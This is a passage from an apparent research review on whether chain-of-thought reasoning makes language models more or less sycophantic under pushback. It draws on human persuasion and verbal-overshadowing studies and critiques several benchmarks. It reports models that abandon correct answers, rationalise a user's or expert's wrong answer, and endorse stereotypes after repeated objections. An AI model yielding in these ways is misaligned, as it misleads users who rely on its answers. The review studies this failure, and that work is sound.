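The confederates in these experiments gave answers without arguing for them. Persuasion experiments usually include arguments, so researchers can use them to test whether people resist by thinking of replies. By the 1970s, several experiments had found that distraction could make people easier to persuade. One explanation was that distracted listeners can't think of counterarguments. Another was effort justification, in which people who work hard to follow a message come to value it more.

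Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) tested these explanations against each other in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*. Students listened to a message in favour of raising their university's tuition fees while keeping track of Xs on a screen, which flashed faster to increase the distraction. One version of the message had weak arguments that were easy to counter, and the other had stronger ones that were hard to counter. The more distracted the students were, the more they agreed with the weak message and the less they agreed with the strong one, whereas effort justification predicts that distraction would make both more persuasive. A second experiment, in which the message argued for lower fees, produced the same pattern.

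Distraction seems to block the thoughts a listener would otherwise have had. Weak messages mostly prompt objections, so distraction makes listeners easier to persuade. When the message is strong, distraction makes them harder to persuade, because the thoughts it blocks are mostly favorable. Distracted people also rely more on cues such as their own mood, and extra time to think can restore their sensitivity to argument quality.

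So thinking helps people resist arguments they can rebut, and makes them more likely to accept arguments they can't. A "strong" argument in this sense only has to be hard for the listener to answer, and a false argument on an unfamiliar subject could easily qualify. Careful thought might therefore make someone who knows little about a subject more likely to accept a false claim about it. Petty, Wells and Brock did not test this directly, since they measured attitudes towards a policy and not answers to factual questions.

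### Giving reasons for a preference

The question "Are you sure?" contains no argument, so anyone who thinks it over has to supply the arguments themselves, and these may favour either side. Some experiments suggest that people can talk themselves out of a good judgement this way, even when nobody has disagreed with them.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts. Jonah Lehrer's book *How We Decide*, as summarised by the blog Neuroscience Marketing, gives the correlation with the experts as .55 for students who only tasted and rated the jams and .11 for those who gave reasons.

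In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler propose a separate mechanism for each. Analysing reasons can lead people to focus on criteria that are poor guides to quality and base their choice on them. Rating many attributes can make every option look moderately good, which makes the options harder to tell apart.

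One objection is that experts cannot say which jam a student ought to like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by measuring people's satisfaction with their own choices. Participants chose a poster to take home. Those who first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster from those who did not, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice features that are easy to put into words, adopt the attitude those features imply, and later return to their original feeling.

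They also point out that changing one's mind after reflection is not harmful in itself and may lead to a better-informed attitude. The risk of harm is greatest when the first impression was sound and the reasons that come to mind had little to do with it. Attitudes are also more likely to shift when a contrary reason happens to be prominent. Disagreement could make one prominent by drawing attention to a particular alternative, but nobody in the jam and poster studies disagreed with the participants.

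It is also uncertain how far these results apply to factual questions. A person can like a jam without knowing why, but someone who does a long multiplication reaches the answer through steps that also justify it, and can check the answer by repeating them. Recalling a country's capital may be closer to liking a jam, because people often know the name without remembering how they learned it.

### Describing a face

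Verbal overshadowing is a related effect in memory, in which describing something makes it harder to recognise later. Recognition, unlike preference, can be scored as right or wrong. In the original 1990 study, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

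Many laboratories later repeated the experiment together after publicly registering their plans. The *Registered Replication Report* (2014) covers two sets of these replications, which differed only in when people wrote the description. Compared with the control group, people who wrote it immediately after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify the robber, and those who wrote it 20 minutes later were 16 percentage points less likely.

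The first of these results, 4 points, is much smaller than the 22 points in the original experiment that used the same order of tasks (Zwaan, 2014, *Verbal overshadowing*). Every laboratory in that set found a smaller effect than the original, and Zwaan's own laboratory, which took part in the replication, found none. Zwaan had expected this because the experiment seemed weak, although the general idea of verbal overshadowing still seemed plausible. The original study also had fewer participants, so its estimate was less precise.

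The combined effect was statistically significant in both sets, so verbal overshadowing appears to be real, but its size depends heavily on timing. A 20-minute delay made the difference between a small effect and a fairly large one. There is also some doubt about whether describing the robber weakens people's memory of the face or makes them more cautious. The robber was in every line-up, so someone who remembered the face but had become too cautious to pick anyone would count as having failed. An experiment also needs line-ups without the robber to distinguish caution from poorer memory.

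### Thinking after someone disagrees

Baron and colleagues changed how much people cared about being right, and Petty, Wells and Brock changed how well people could think while listening. The people who described a face or explained their taste in jam faced no opposition. None of these experiments compared people who think over an objection to their correct factual answer with people who reply at once, so any prediction about thinking under pushback has to combine results from different tasks.

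Together, these experiments suggest that thinking helps people most when they have something reliable to check or know enough to answer the objection. Asch's students could look at the lines again, and Petty, Wells and Brock's students knew enough about university fees to recognize the weak arguments. Thinking is riskier when a sound first impression is hard to put into words, because the reasons that come to mind may support a different answer. It may also do little against normative influence. Some of Asch's students knew the right answer but said the wrong one aloud, and thinking more about the lines would not have given them a reason to give the right one.

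## Four hypotheses about language models

The experiments on people suggest several ways thinking could help or harm someone who faces an objection, and each has a counterpart for language models. The interference, monitoring and rationalisation hypotheses explain how reasoning could raise a model's flip rate, and the verification hypothesis explains how it could lower it. The four hypotheses are compatible, since reasoning could help a model check one claim successfully and lead it to rationalise accepting another.

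### Interference

According to the interference hypothesis, reasoning makes small models less robust to social pressure because the pushback and the growing reasoning trace compete with the task for limited capacity. The mechanism is similar to the one in distraction theory, except that the competition comes from text rather than worry. The hypothesis assumes that a model can keep only a limited amount of competing material separate, that small models have less of this capacity, and that reasoning uses more of it than it frees.

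Good evidence supports a limit that depends on model size. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a memory test in which old information interferes with new. A model read a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "visual art: Basquiat", with 46 categories mixed together, and then had to give the latest entry in each. As the number of entries per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. At moderate loads, most wrong answers were earlier entries from the same category. Larger models resisted this interference better, but the amount of text a model can accept made no significant difference. In three of four comparisons, the reasoning version of a model did no better than the ordinary one.

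It is less certain whether a trace adds to the load. Each new token that a model writes draws on earlier tokens through attention weights, which add up to one. If *A* is the total unnormalised weight on the user's input and *B* the total on the trace so far, the input receives a share of *A*/(*A* + *B*), which shrinks as the trace grows. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that this share falls as reasoning gets longer. However, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lost information, because the trace may restate the question. Extra text can also shorten reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems when other material was added to the prompt.

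Irrelevant text does little harm in some tests. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave models a four-step chain of if-then rules mixed with up to 128 rules about unrelated terms. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% accuracy with 32 irrelevant rules, and the lowest score among models that reached 128 was 80%. These rules could not be mistaken for the answer, whereas Wang and Sun's old entries were rival answers to the same question. If similarity matters more than quantity, a user's brief mention of a wrong answer could interfere more than pages of irrelevant text.

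Longer reasoning could lower accuracy because each step has some chance of error and the errors accumulate, so a fall in accuracy would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts this simpler explanation with limited attention.

### Monitoring

According to the monitoring hypothesis, reasoning does harm because it reopens questions that direct recall answers correctly. This explanation requires that the first answer is reliable, that a model with room to reason reconsiders the question, and that it may not recognise the right answer when it returns to it. Asking "Are you sure?" could be enough to cause the problem, even if the user suggests no alternative.

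Several findings fit these assumptions, although none involves pushback. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that discard a correct answer they were given and keep thinking. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B given one worked example scored 89.9% without thinking and 81.9% with it. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but sometimes replaced a correct first response on questions about everyday physics.

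More reviewing is also associated with wrong answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared different traces for the same question across ten models and found that the traces with less reviewing were more often correct. However, a model may review more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. *First Try Matters* (2025) also suggests that reopening an answer is often harmless. Most reflections after the first candidate answer confirmed it, and together the reflections raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%.

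The human evidence for this hypothesis is weaker than its name suggests, because recalling a fact is more like recalling a memorised sum than making a practised putt, and pressure did not disrupt memorised sums. The closest human parallel may be the students whose judgements of jam matched the experts' less closely after they analysed their reasons.

### Rationalisation

According to the rationalisation hypothesis, reasoning makes a model less robust to social pressure because it produces arguments for the user's wrong answer. The hypothesis assumes that the reasoning trace starts from the user's answer, that later steps build on earlier ones, and that the model lacks the knowledge to refute the resulting argument. The harm should be greatest when the user names an answer or claims authority, for instance by mentioning a medical degree.

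*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) finds that the first step in a reasoning trace strongly influences the steps that follow. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, offer some evidence that models also work backwards from the answers they are given. They tested models on stories that require the reader to work out what each character believes. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode did much better when they removed the multiple-choice options. With the options present, its traces showed that it had looked for the most plausible one instead of working through the story. An answer suggested by a user could have a similar effect, but the options in this experiment were part of the question and nobody argued for them.

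### Verification

According to the verification hypothesis, reasoning protects a model against social pressure whenever the model can check the user's claim. A model can repeat a multiplication or reread a passage, but it may be unable to check an obscure date it only half remembers. The hypothesis assumes that the model uses its reasoning to check the claim and acts on the result.

Another part of Islam and colleagues' experiment gives some support. They added a statement that contradicted a step in the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. The seven models trained to answer directly almost never gave that answer, while the nine reasoning models gave it in 7.5% to 72.5% of trials. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero, and a Llama-based model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 72.5%. However, these models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason.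 The prompt also did not explain what to do about contradictions, so some models may have detected the contradiction and followed the rules anyway.

A model that can reason may still fail to check claims. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much different sources influenced four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. Sources with specious numbers swayed the models about as much as sources with a plausible method, whether thinking was on or off. So the hypothesis may hold only for the claims a model does check, which are fewer than those it could check.

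A model's inability to check a claim can explain why reasoning stops protecting it from social pressure, but not why reasoning makes it less robust than answering immediately. Some other mechanism must cause that decline.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table sets out where reasoning should raise the flip rate most, where it should do little harm or help, and why the harm might be greater in small models.

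| Hypothesis | Most harm | Little harm, or protection | Why small models might lose more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Multi-step problems with much irrelevant text | Short questions that need one step | They have less capacity to keep rival items apart |
| Monitoring | Well-known facts, even after a bare "Are you sure?" | Problems that the model has to work out | They hold facts less firmly, so a second attempt is more likely to differ |
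| Rationalisation | Objections that name a wrong answer or cite authority | Objections that name no alternative | They know less that would refute the user |
| Verification | Claims that the model cannot check, and only those | Claims that a calculation or a text can settle | They can check fewer claims reliably |

Asking "Are you sure?" about the capital of France is a good test of monitoring because the other hypotheses predict little harm. The question is short, the user names no rival answer, and the model should be able to confirm what it knows. An arithmetic problem with a named wrong answer distinguishes rationalisation from verification, because the user has supplied an answer to argue for but the model can redo the sum. An experimenter could separate interference from rationalisation by replacing the trace with irrelevant text of the same length. If the arguments in the trace cause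 the harm, the harm should disappear.

The explanations in the last column are less certain than the rest. A large model recalls more facts directly, so it has more correct answers to reconsider. It may also write a more convincing argument for a wrong answer. Reasoning could therefore harm large models more than small ones under either the monitoring or the rationalisation hypothesis.

### A two-state example

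A simple calculation shows how repeated checking can do harm even if each check usually goes well. Suppose a model starts with 100 right answers. At each re-check, it loses a right answer with probability *p* and regains a lost one with probability *q*. With *p* = 0.15 and *q* = 0.10, it has 85 right answers after one re-check. At the next it keeps 85% of those, about 72, and recovers 10% of the 15 it had lost, for a total of about 74. After *n* re-checks, the share that is right is

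*L* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *p* − *q*)ⁿ, where *L* = *q*/(*p* + *q*)

As *n* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the share approaches *L*, where the model regains answers as fast as it loses them.

| Re-checks | *p* = 0.15, *q* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 98% |
| 2 | 74% | 97% |
| 5 | 54% | 95% |
| 10 | 43% | 94% |
| Limit | 40% | 94% |

The effect of reasoning on the flip rate, *D*, could be positive or negative, as these invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a model makes one re-check when it answers immediately and five when it reasons. If every re-check has the rates in the middle column, reasoning raises the flip rate from 15% to 46%, so *D* is +31 points. If reasoning also makes each re-check more reliable, as in the right-hand column, the flip rate falls from 15% to 5%, so *D* is −10 points. Under monitoring, reasoning adds checks of the same quality,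 while under verification it makes the checks better.

The calculation also shows that the flip rate can rise while overall accuracy improves. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives from the same model that repeated checking raises accuracy only if accuracy starts below *L*, apart from an allowance for error. The flip rate counts only answers that were right at first, so accuracy on those answers starts at 100%, and extra checks can only lower it unless *p* is zero. With the rates in the right-hand column, a model that began with 60% of all its answers right would climb towards 94% with repeated checks, while its flip rate would rise from 2% to about 6%.

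The most important assumption is that *p* and *q* stay the same from one re-check to the next. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this on eight models, five of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They re-asked each question for five rounds, showing the model only its latest answer. Rates measured in a single round closely predicted accuracy in later rounds. But Yang and colleagues say they do not know whether this extends to long chains of thought, in which a model can see all its earlier attempts. A model that sees it has confirmed an answer three times may be less likely to change it on the fourth check.

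The example also assumes that all questions are equally fragile. Suppose instead that half the answers are secure, with *p* = 0, while the other half have *p* = 0.30, and *q* is 0.10 for all of them. The first re-check still loses 15% of the right answers, but the long-run share is 62.5% instead of 40%. Guo and colleagues found that real answers do differ in this way, so projecting the average from one re-check onto many would exaggerate the harm.

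The number of re-checks may also depend on whether the model is right. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that on problems from a math competition, models were about six times as likely to be backtracking near the end of a wrong trace as near the end of a right one. If models tend to stop once they have the right answer, fewer right answers go through the later checks than in the example.

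The actual rates at which models lose right answers and repair wrong ones vary widely. *REIN* (2026) describes a system that reviews its own drafts. It lost 22 of 2,454 right answers (0.9%) and repaired 82 of 747 wrong ones (11.0%). If those rates stayed constant, its long-run share of right answers would be 92%. Lee's results for Qwen3-4B under pushback imply a long-run share of 59% when replies could run to 96 tokens and 76% when they could run to 1,024. But the model lost more right answers at the first challenge when it could write longer replies, so the long-run share alone is a poor guide to what a user sees after one objection.

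### "Mind Your Step (by Step)"

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether human research can predict when reasoning harms models. The researchers took six kinds of task in which thinking or explaining makes people perform worse, and gave versions of them to models with and without chain-of-thought. They expected harm only where the limitation behind the human failure also applied to models, which they predicted for three of the six.

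GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, did all six tasks. The table shows its accuracy on each task except the vehicle task, where it shows the number of passes the model needed to learn a list, so lower is better.

| Task | Expected harm? | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars (subset of ten) | Yes | 94.0% | 62.5% |
| Matching faces | Yes | 64.0% | 51.2% |
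| Vehicles with exceptions | Yes | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Logical inconsistency (one of three question sets) | No | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Tilting cups | No | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing an apartment (easiest sets) | No | 80% | 87% |

In the grammar task, the model was given 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. The full set had 4,400 questions from 100 grammars. People do worse at this task when they put their reasoning into words, because the patterns are easier to pick up than to describe. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. When GPT-4o wrote several lines of thought and voted on the best, it scored only 64.5% on a subset of the questions. The strongest models had the largest drops, while models with 8 billion parameters scored near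 chance with either prompt, so their scores could not fall much.

The face task drew on verbal overshadowing. Each model saw a picture of a face and had to pick out the same person from five other pictures. All six models did worse with chain-of-thought, although the drop for one was not statistically significant. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 29.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. Unlike the bank robbery experiment, this task did not test memory after a delay, because the model could still see the original face.

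In the vehicle task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the class 80% of the time, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. With direct answers, the models soon learned all ten labels. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o kept looking for a general rule and levelled off at about eight out of ten, much like DeCaro and colleagues' students, who held on to a rule that worked three-quarters of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus also needed more than twice as many passes with chain-of-thought as with direct answers. In the human version of the task, people gave their explanations after the feedback, whereas the models reasoned before each guess.

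Models mostly did not show the human pattern in the other three tasks. In one, people who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. This task is the closest of the six to rationalisation, yet chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1 70B from 55.6% to 81.6% on the question set in the table. Telling models to explain the inconsistency gave much the same results as simply telling them to reason. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best score without reasoning, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought can harm only models that do reasonably well without it.

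In the cup task, people judge how much water two differently shaped cups need to spill at the same angle, and do better if they imagine tilting the cups. Models have no experience of movement, and chain-of-thought made no significant difference to any of the five tested. In the apartment task, people choose badly when they deliberate over more details than they can remember. The models had every detail in the prompt, and both Claude models usually chose better with chain-of-thought. On the easiest sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse, largely because it often gave no answer.

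Liu and colleagues also compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chain-of-thought. Their tasks produced significantly more failures, and larger ones, so human research was a useful guide to where reasoning does harm. It is less clear how well shared limitations explain the split between the tasks. Deciding whether a model shares a human limitation takes judgement, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different versions of the last three tasks might have produced the human pattern.

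The grammar and face results favour the monitoring hypothesis, since direct judgements were better than reasoned ones. The apartment results count against the interference hypothesis, because reasoning helped most models combine a lot of information. But nobody disagreed with the models in any of the six tasks, and almost all the models were far larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Limits of the human analogy

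None of the hypotheses requires a model to feel anxious. Distraction theory attributes choking in people to worry, but an objection can take up a model's capacity just because the model has to process its text. This makes the hypotheses easier to test, since an experimenter can change the text without establishing whether the model is under stress. It also means a cash prize or a camera has no obvious counterpart for a model, so findings about different kinds of pressure on people transfer poorly to models.

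Unlike worry, written reasoning can also reduce the load on memory. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Nye and colleagues (2021), who trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" and reuse them. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), even a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored intermediate values in its reasoning tokens on two artificial tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, Zhang (2026) shows in theory that running a model with a small internal state for more steps gives it more computation but no more memory, whereas writing the steps down gives it both.

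A reasoning trace provides lasting storage, but it also takes up context and may contain mistakes (*Understanding LLM Failures*, 2026). The interference hypothesis predicts the most harm on multi-step problems, where storing intermediate results should also help most. People may reason step by step because of interference. In a word-analogy experiment by Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), interference from similar meanings made both people and models less accurate, and led people to work through the problem in sequence.

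The finding that people with high working memory choke most is the hardest to transfer to models. Wang and Sun propose resistance to interference as a measure of a model's working memory, and by that measure large models have more. If models followed the human pattern, reasoning under pushback would harm large models most, which is the reverse of the claim under test. The grammar results in "Mind Your Step" resemble the human pattern, since the best models lost the most performance.

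If people with high capacity choke because they rely on demanding methods, pressure might not hurt a small model, which has no such method to disrupt. On a grammar task, a small model also starts near chance, so its score has little room to fall. The flip rate partly corrects for this low starting score because it counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. If *D* still rises with size on those questions, models resemble the people who choked. If it falls, support for the interference hypothesis has to come from measurements of models such as Wang and Sun's, because the human results show the opposite pattern.

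## Experiments that turn reasoning on and off under pushback

"Mind Your Step" compared answers with and without reasoning when nobody disagreed with the model. Newer experiments make the same comparison while a user, an expert or a group of peers supports a wrong answer. Two of them compare a model trained to think before it replies with a related model trained to answer directly. The rest keep the model the same and change the prompt or the reasoning setting. Reasoning made small models yield more often in some of these experiments and less often in others.

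### Qwen3 on medical questions

*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3 at three sizes. The Instruct version answers directly, and the Thinking version writes a reasoning trace first. The researchers tested both on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once for each of the three wrong options, with an added line in which the user named that option as the probable answer.

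Because the suggestion is inside the question, the experiment measures sycophancy but not capitulation.

The raw score covers only questions that the model got right without a suggestion. It is the share of trials in which the model then adopted the wrong answer the user named. Some models change their answers whenever the prompt changes, and a few of those changes will land on the user's answer by luck. To correct for this, Christophe and colleagues look at how often a model switched to a wrong option that the user had not named. For a question with *n* options, they calculate

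*K* = (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 2) × (switches to an unnamed wrong option)/(all switches away from the right answer)

adjusted score = raw score − *K*/(*n* − 1)

and set the result to zero if it is negative.

Suppose a model gets 100 questions right, which gives 300 trials. It adopts the user's answer in 60 of them and picks another wrong option in 12. The raw score is 0.20, *K* is 0.25, and the adjusted score is about 0.12. This correction is too large. The 12 other switches averaged six for each of the two options the user didn't name, so about six of the 60 adoptions should be due to chance. That is 2% of the trials, but the formula subtracts 8 percentage points. The figures differ because *K* is a share of the 72 changed answers, while the raw score is a share of all 300 trials.

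| Qwen3 model | Right without a suggestion | Right with one | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Instruct | 74.0% | 67.0% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 4B Thinking | 77.1% | 65.9% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 30B Instruct | 85.6% | 79.7% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 30B Thinking | 89.6% | 85.1% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 235B Instruct | 91.4% | 84.6% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 235B Thinking | 92.9% | 86.9% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The Thinking version was more sycophantic at 4 billion parameters and less sycophantic at 30 and 235 billion. The raw scores show the same pattern, so the faulty correction does not create it. The accuracy figures are also consistent with it, since the 4B Thinking model started three points ahead of its counterpart and finished one point behind. The claim under test predicts this pattern, with *D* above zero in a small model and below zero in larger ones.

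This result rests on one small pair, however, and the table has no error margins. The table also has two visible mistakes. First, it gives *K* as 0.00 for all six models, but a *K* of zero could not turn a raw score of 0.21 into 0.19. Second, these six models have exactly the same numbers for trials in which the user claimed to be a medical expert as for the plain suggestion. Other models in the table reacted strongly to the claim of expertise. For example, the original Qwen3-4B, which has both modes in one model, went from an adjusted score of 0.30 to 0.52. Somebody probably copied one set of columns over the other for the six models. The repeated numbers resemble the other Qwen3 models' results for the plain suggestion, so they are most likely the plain-suggestion results.

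Christophe and colleagues' main claim about reasoning is that the Thinking models held up about as well as the Instruct models against a plain suggestion but collapsed when the suggestion came from an expert. Their chart is meant to show this collapse, but the table contradicts it. They suggest that the models use their reasoning traces to rationalise the expert's answer, but they do not count how often this happens.

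Another variant moved the mention of a medical expert from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The model read there that it was assisting a medical expert, and the user made the plain suggestion. The Thinking models lost almost no more accuracy than they did with the plain suggestion alone. The rationalisation hypothesis predicts more harm when a user has authority, but it does not explain why the position of one sentence should matter so much.

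### Olmo 3 over 25 turns

In the *SPINE* benchmark, Tang and colleagues compared the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, under repeated objections. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user with a false belief and answers each of Olmo's replies with one sentence. It can choose plain disagreement or one of 23 kinds of fallacy, such as an appeal to pity. The conversation ends when Olmo asserts the false belief as a general truth, which counts as a collapse, or after 25 turns.

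Each model received 100 questions that assume something false (for example, that traffic lights detect cars by weight) and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had ended in collapse by each point.

| | 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, Instruct | 17 | 27 | 44 |
| Stereotypes, Think | 25 | 45 | 62 |
| False assumptions, Instruct | 57 | 70 | 90 |
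| False assumptions, Think | 57 | 70 | 88 |

With 100 items per model, these differences are imprecise. If we treat the two sets of conversations as independent samples, the 95% confidence intervals are 18 ± 14 points for stereotypes and −2 ± 9 points for false assumptions. The stereotype result suggests that the Think model collapsed more often, but the true gap could be from 4 to 32 points. The false-assumption result is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Since both models answered the same questions, an item-by-item comparison would probably narrow these intervals.

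The figures for false assumptions also include 37 items per model where the first reply was already wrong. Without those items, the Instruct model collapsed on 53 of 63 (84%) and the Think model on 51 of 63 (81%). These numbers are closer to a flip rate, and the difference between the models is still too small to interpret.

The stereotype result depends on what counts as yielding. Tang and colleagues define collapse strictly and separately record "soft caves", in which the model stops stating the correct position without asserting the false one. Among the stereotype conversations that never collapsed, 52 of the Instruct model's 56 contained a soft cave, compared with 15 of the Think model's 38. When either kind of yielding counts, Instruct yielded in 96 conversations and Think in 77, the reverse of their order under the strict definition. For false assumptions, the counts are 98 for Instruct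 and 90 for Think.

The Think model endorsed stereotypes outright more often, while the Instruct model more often left them unchallenged. The Think model also recommended treating someone differently because of their group in 15 conversations, compared with 8 for the Instruct model. Think would be better for users who want a clear correction, and Instruct for users who might act on an explicit endorsement.

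Some of the gap may come from the procedure. The judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, reads the model's reasoning trace when a reply is borderline, and only the Think model has one. A trace that mentions giving in could lead the judge to label the reply a collapse, whereas the same reply from the Instruct model would pass. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns, but that does not show whether the judge is equally strict with both models. The simulated user also adapts to each reply, so the two models faced different objections after the first turn.

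The interference hypothesis predicts that reasoning becomes more harmful as a conversation gets longer. On stereotypes, the gap grew from 8 points at turn 5 to 18 at turn 10 and then stayed there. The Olmo models saw only the ten most recent turns, so the amount of text they processed also stopped growing at about that point. But these results give the hypothesis little support, because a gap between two cumulative rates often levels off as the conversations in which the model is more easily swayed end, and no gap appeared for false assumptions.

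### Short reasoning and expert endorsement

Researchers can test the effect of reasoning by prompting the same model to answer with and without chain-of-thought. This avoids a problem with comparing two trained versions of a model, where either the reasoning or the training could explain the difference. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) used this method on nine models with at least 1 billion parameters.

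A note preceded each question. In the strongest versions, it said either that leading experts considered one option the only correct answer or that nearly everyone had chosen it. The note gave no reasons and pointed to the right answer in some trials and the wrong one in others. Harmful compliance is a flip rate, the share of initially right answers that a misleading note overturned. Beneficial compliance is the share of initially wrong answers that a helpful note corrected. The chain-of-thought prompt allowed one or two sentences of reasoning and told the model to ignore "irrelevant social noise".

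On moral questions, when models reasoned, their average rate of harmful compliance rose from 37.1% to 50.7% and their average rate of beneficial compliance rose from 36.8% to 51.0%. The table gives both rates for each model under the strongest notes.

| Model | Harmful, direct | Harmful, reasoning | Beneficial, direct | Beneficial, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.5% | 90.7% | 12.5% | 92.4% |
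| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.9% | 74.5% | 62.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 57.1% | 36.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.4% | 35.5% | 44.5% | 38.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 45.6% | 33.4% | 46.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.4% | 31.3% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2% | 48.5% | 62.4% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 34.1% | 15.3% | 31.3% |

Harmful compliance rose in six of the nine models, although the paper's text gives the number as seven. It rose in all three small models, by 79, 7 and 19 points. It also rose by about 21 points each in two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

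These figures need a good deal of caution. Without any note, the models chose the benchmark's preferred moral answer only 50.3% of the time on two-option questions, which is about chance. The division into "right" and "wrong" answers is therefore nearly arbitrary, and a model that follows notes at some fixed rate will have almost equal harmful and beneficial compliance, whatever its moral judgement.

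With only two options, a model that changes its answer for any reason lands on the option in the note. If reasoning produced answers unrelated to either the first answer or the note, both rates would be 50%. The averages with reasoning are 50.7% and 51.0%. Kim and Flanigan do not report how often answers changed when the model reasoned without a note, the control needed to rule this out. The note did have some effect, because compliance rose with the strength of its wording in every prompting condition. The 1B and 3B Llama models also ended far above 50%.

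Their scores may come from an error in how the software read answers. It took the first mention of "Option A" or "Option B" in a reply as the answer. A model that answers directly mentions one option, but a model that reasons may first mention the option in the note and then reject it, which the software would record as compliance. This error would seriously affect only the reasoning condition, and it would raise both harmful and beneficial compliance, as in the results.

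Factual questions are a fairer test, since the models answered 69.1% of them correctly without a note. Reasoning raised average harmful compliance on these questions too, from 31.8% to 47.4%. The models still followed helpful notes more readily than misleading ones, but the ratio of beneficial to harmful compliance, averaged over the models, fell from 1.58 to 1.18. These results rely on the same method of reading answers.

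Kim and Flanigan also checked whether the two-sentence limit on reasoning had caused the harm. They let GPT-4o reason freely, for up to 1,500 tokens, on moral questions that came with an expert's note. Harmful compliance was 10.0% with direct answers, 32.1% with short reasoning and 56.0% with free reasoning. A longer reply also gives the model more room to mention the expert's option before its final answer, so the increase may partly reflect the scoring.

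### Chain-of-thought against a group of peers

Qu and colleagues found the opposite effect on right answers in an experiment with six simulated peers. Their four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions before and after seeing the peers' choices, which came without reasons. When all six peers chose the same wrong option, the models abandoned 63.9% of their right answers without chain-of-thought and 36.5% with it.

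Reasoning therefore had a protective effect of 27 points in models close to the size at which it is supposed to do harm. The peers had also agreed on a named answer, and the rationalisation hypothesis predicts the most damage in that condition.

However, the models also became harder to correct. When all six peers gave the right answer, models that had started out wrong adopted it 52.7% of the time without chain-of-thought and 32.5% with it. Most of the difference came from models keeping their first wrong answer, which happened in 27.4% of cases without reasoning and 50.3% with it.

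The balance between the two effects depends on initial accuracy, *a*. Suppose unanimous peers contradict right and wrong answers equally often. Reasoning then saves 27.4 of every 100 right answers and forgoes 20.2 of every 100 possible corrections, so it leaves more answers right when

27.4*a* > 20.2(1 − *a*)

which holds when *a* is above about 42%. In practice, peers are more likely to be unanimous when they are right, and that would raise the threshold.

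When the peers split between several answers, chain-of-thought no longer reduced the loss of right answers but still reduced corrections. Of the right answers lost under a split group, the share replaced by a wrong option that no peer had chosen was 16.3% when the models answered directly and 23.3% when they reasoned. Losses of this kind are hard to attribute to social pressure.

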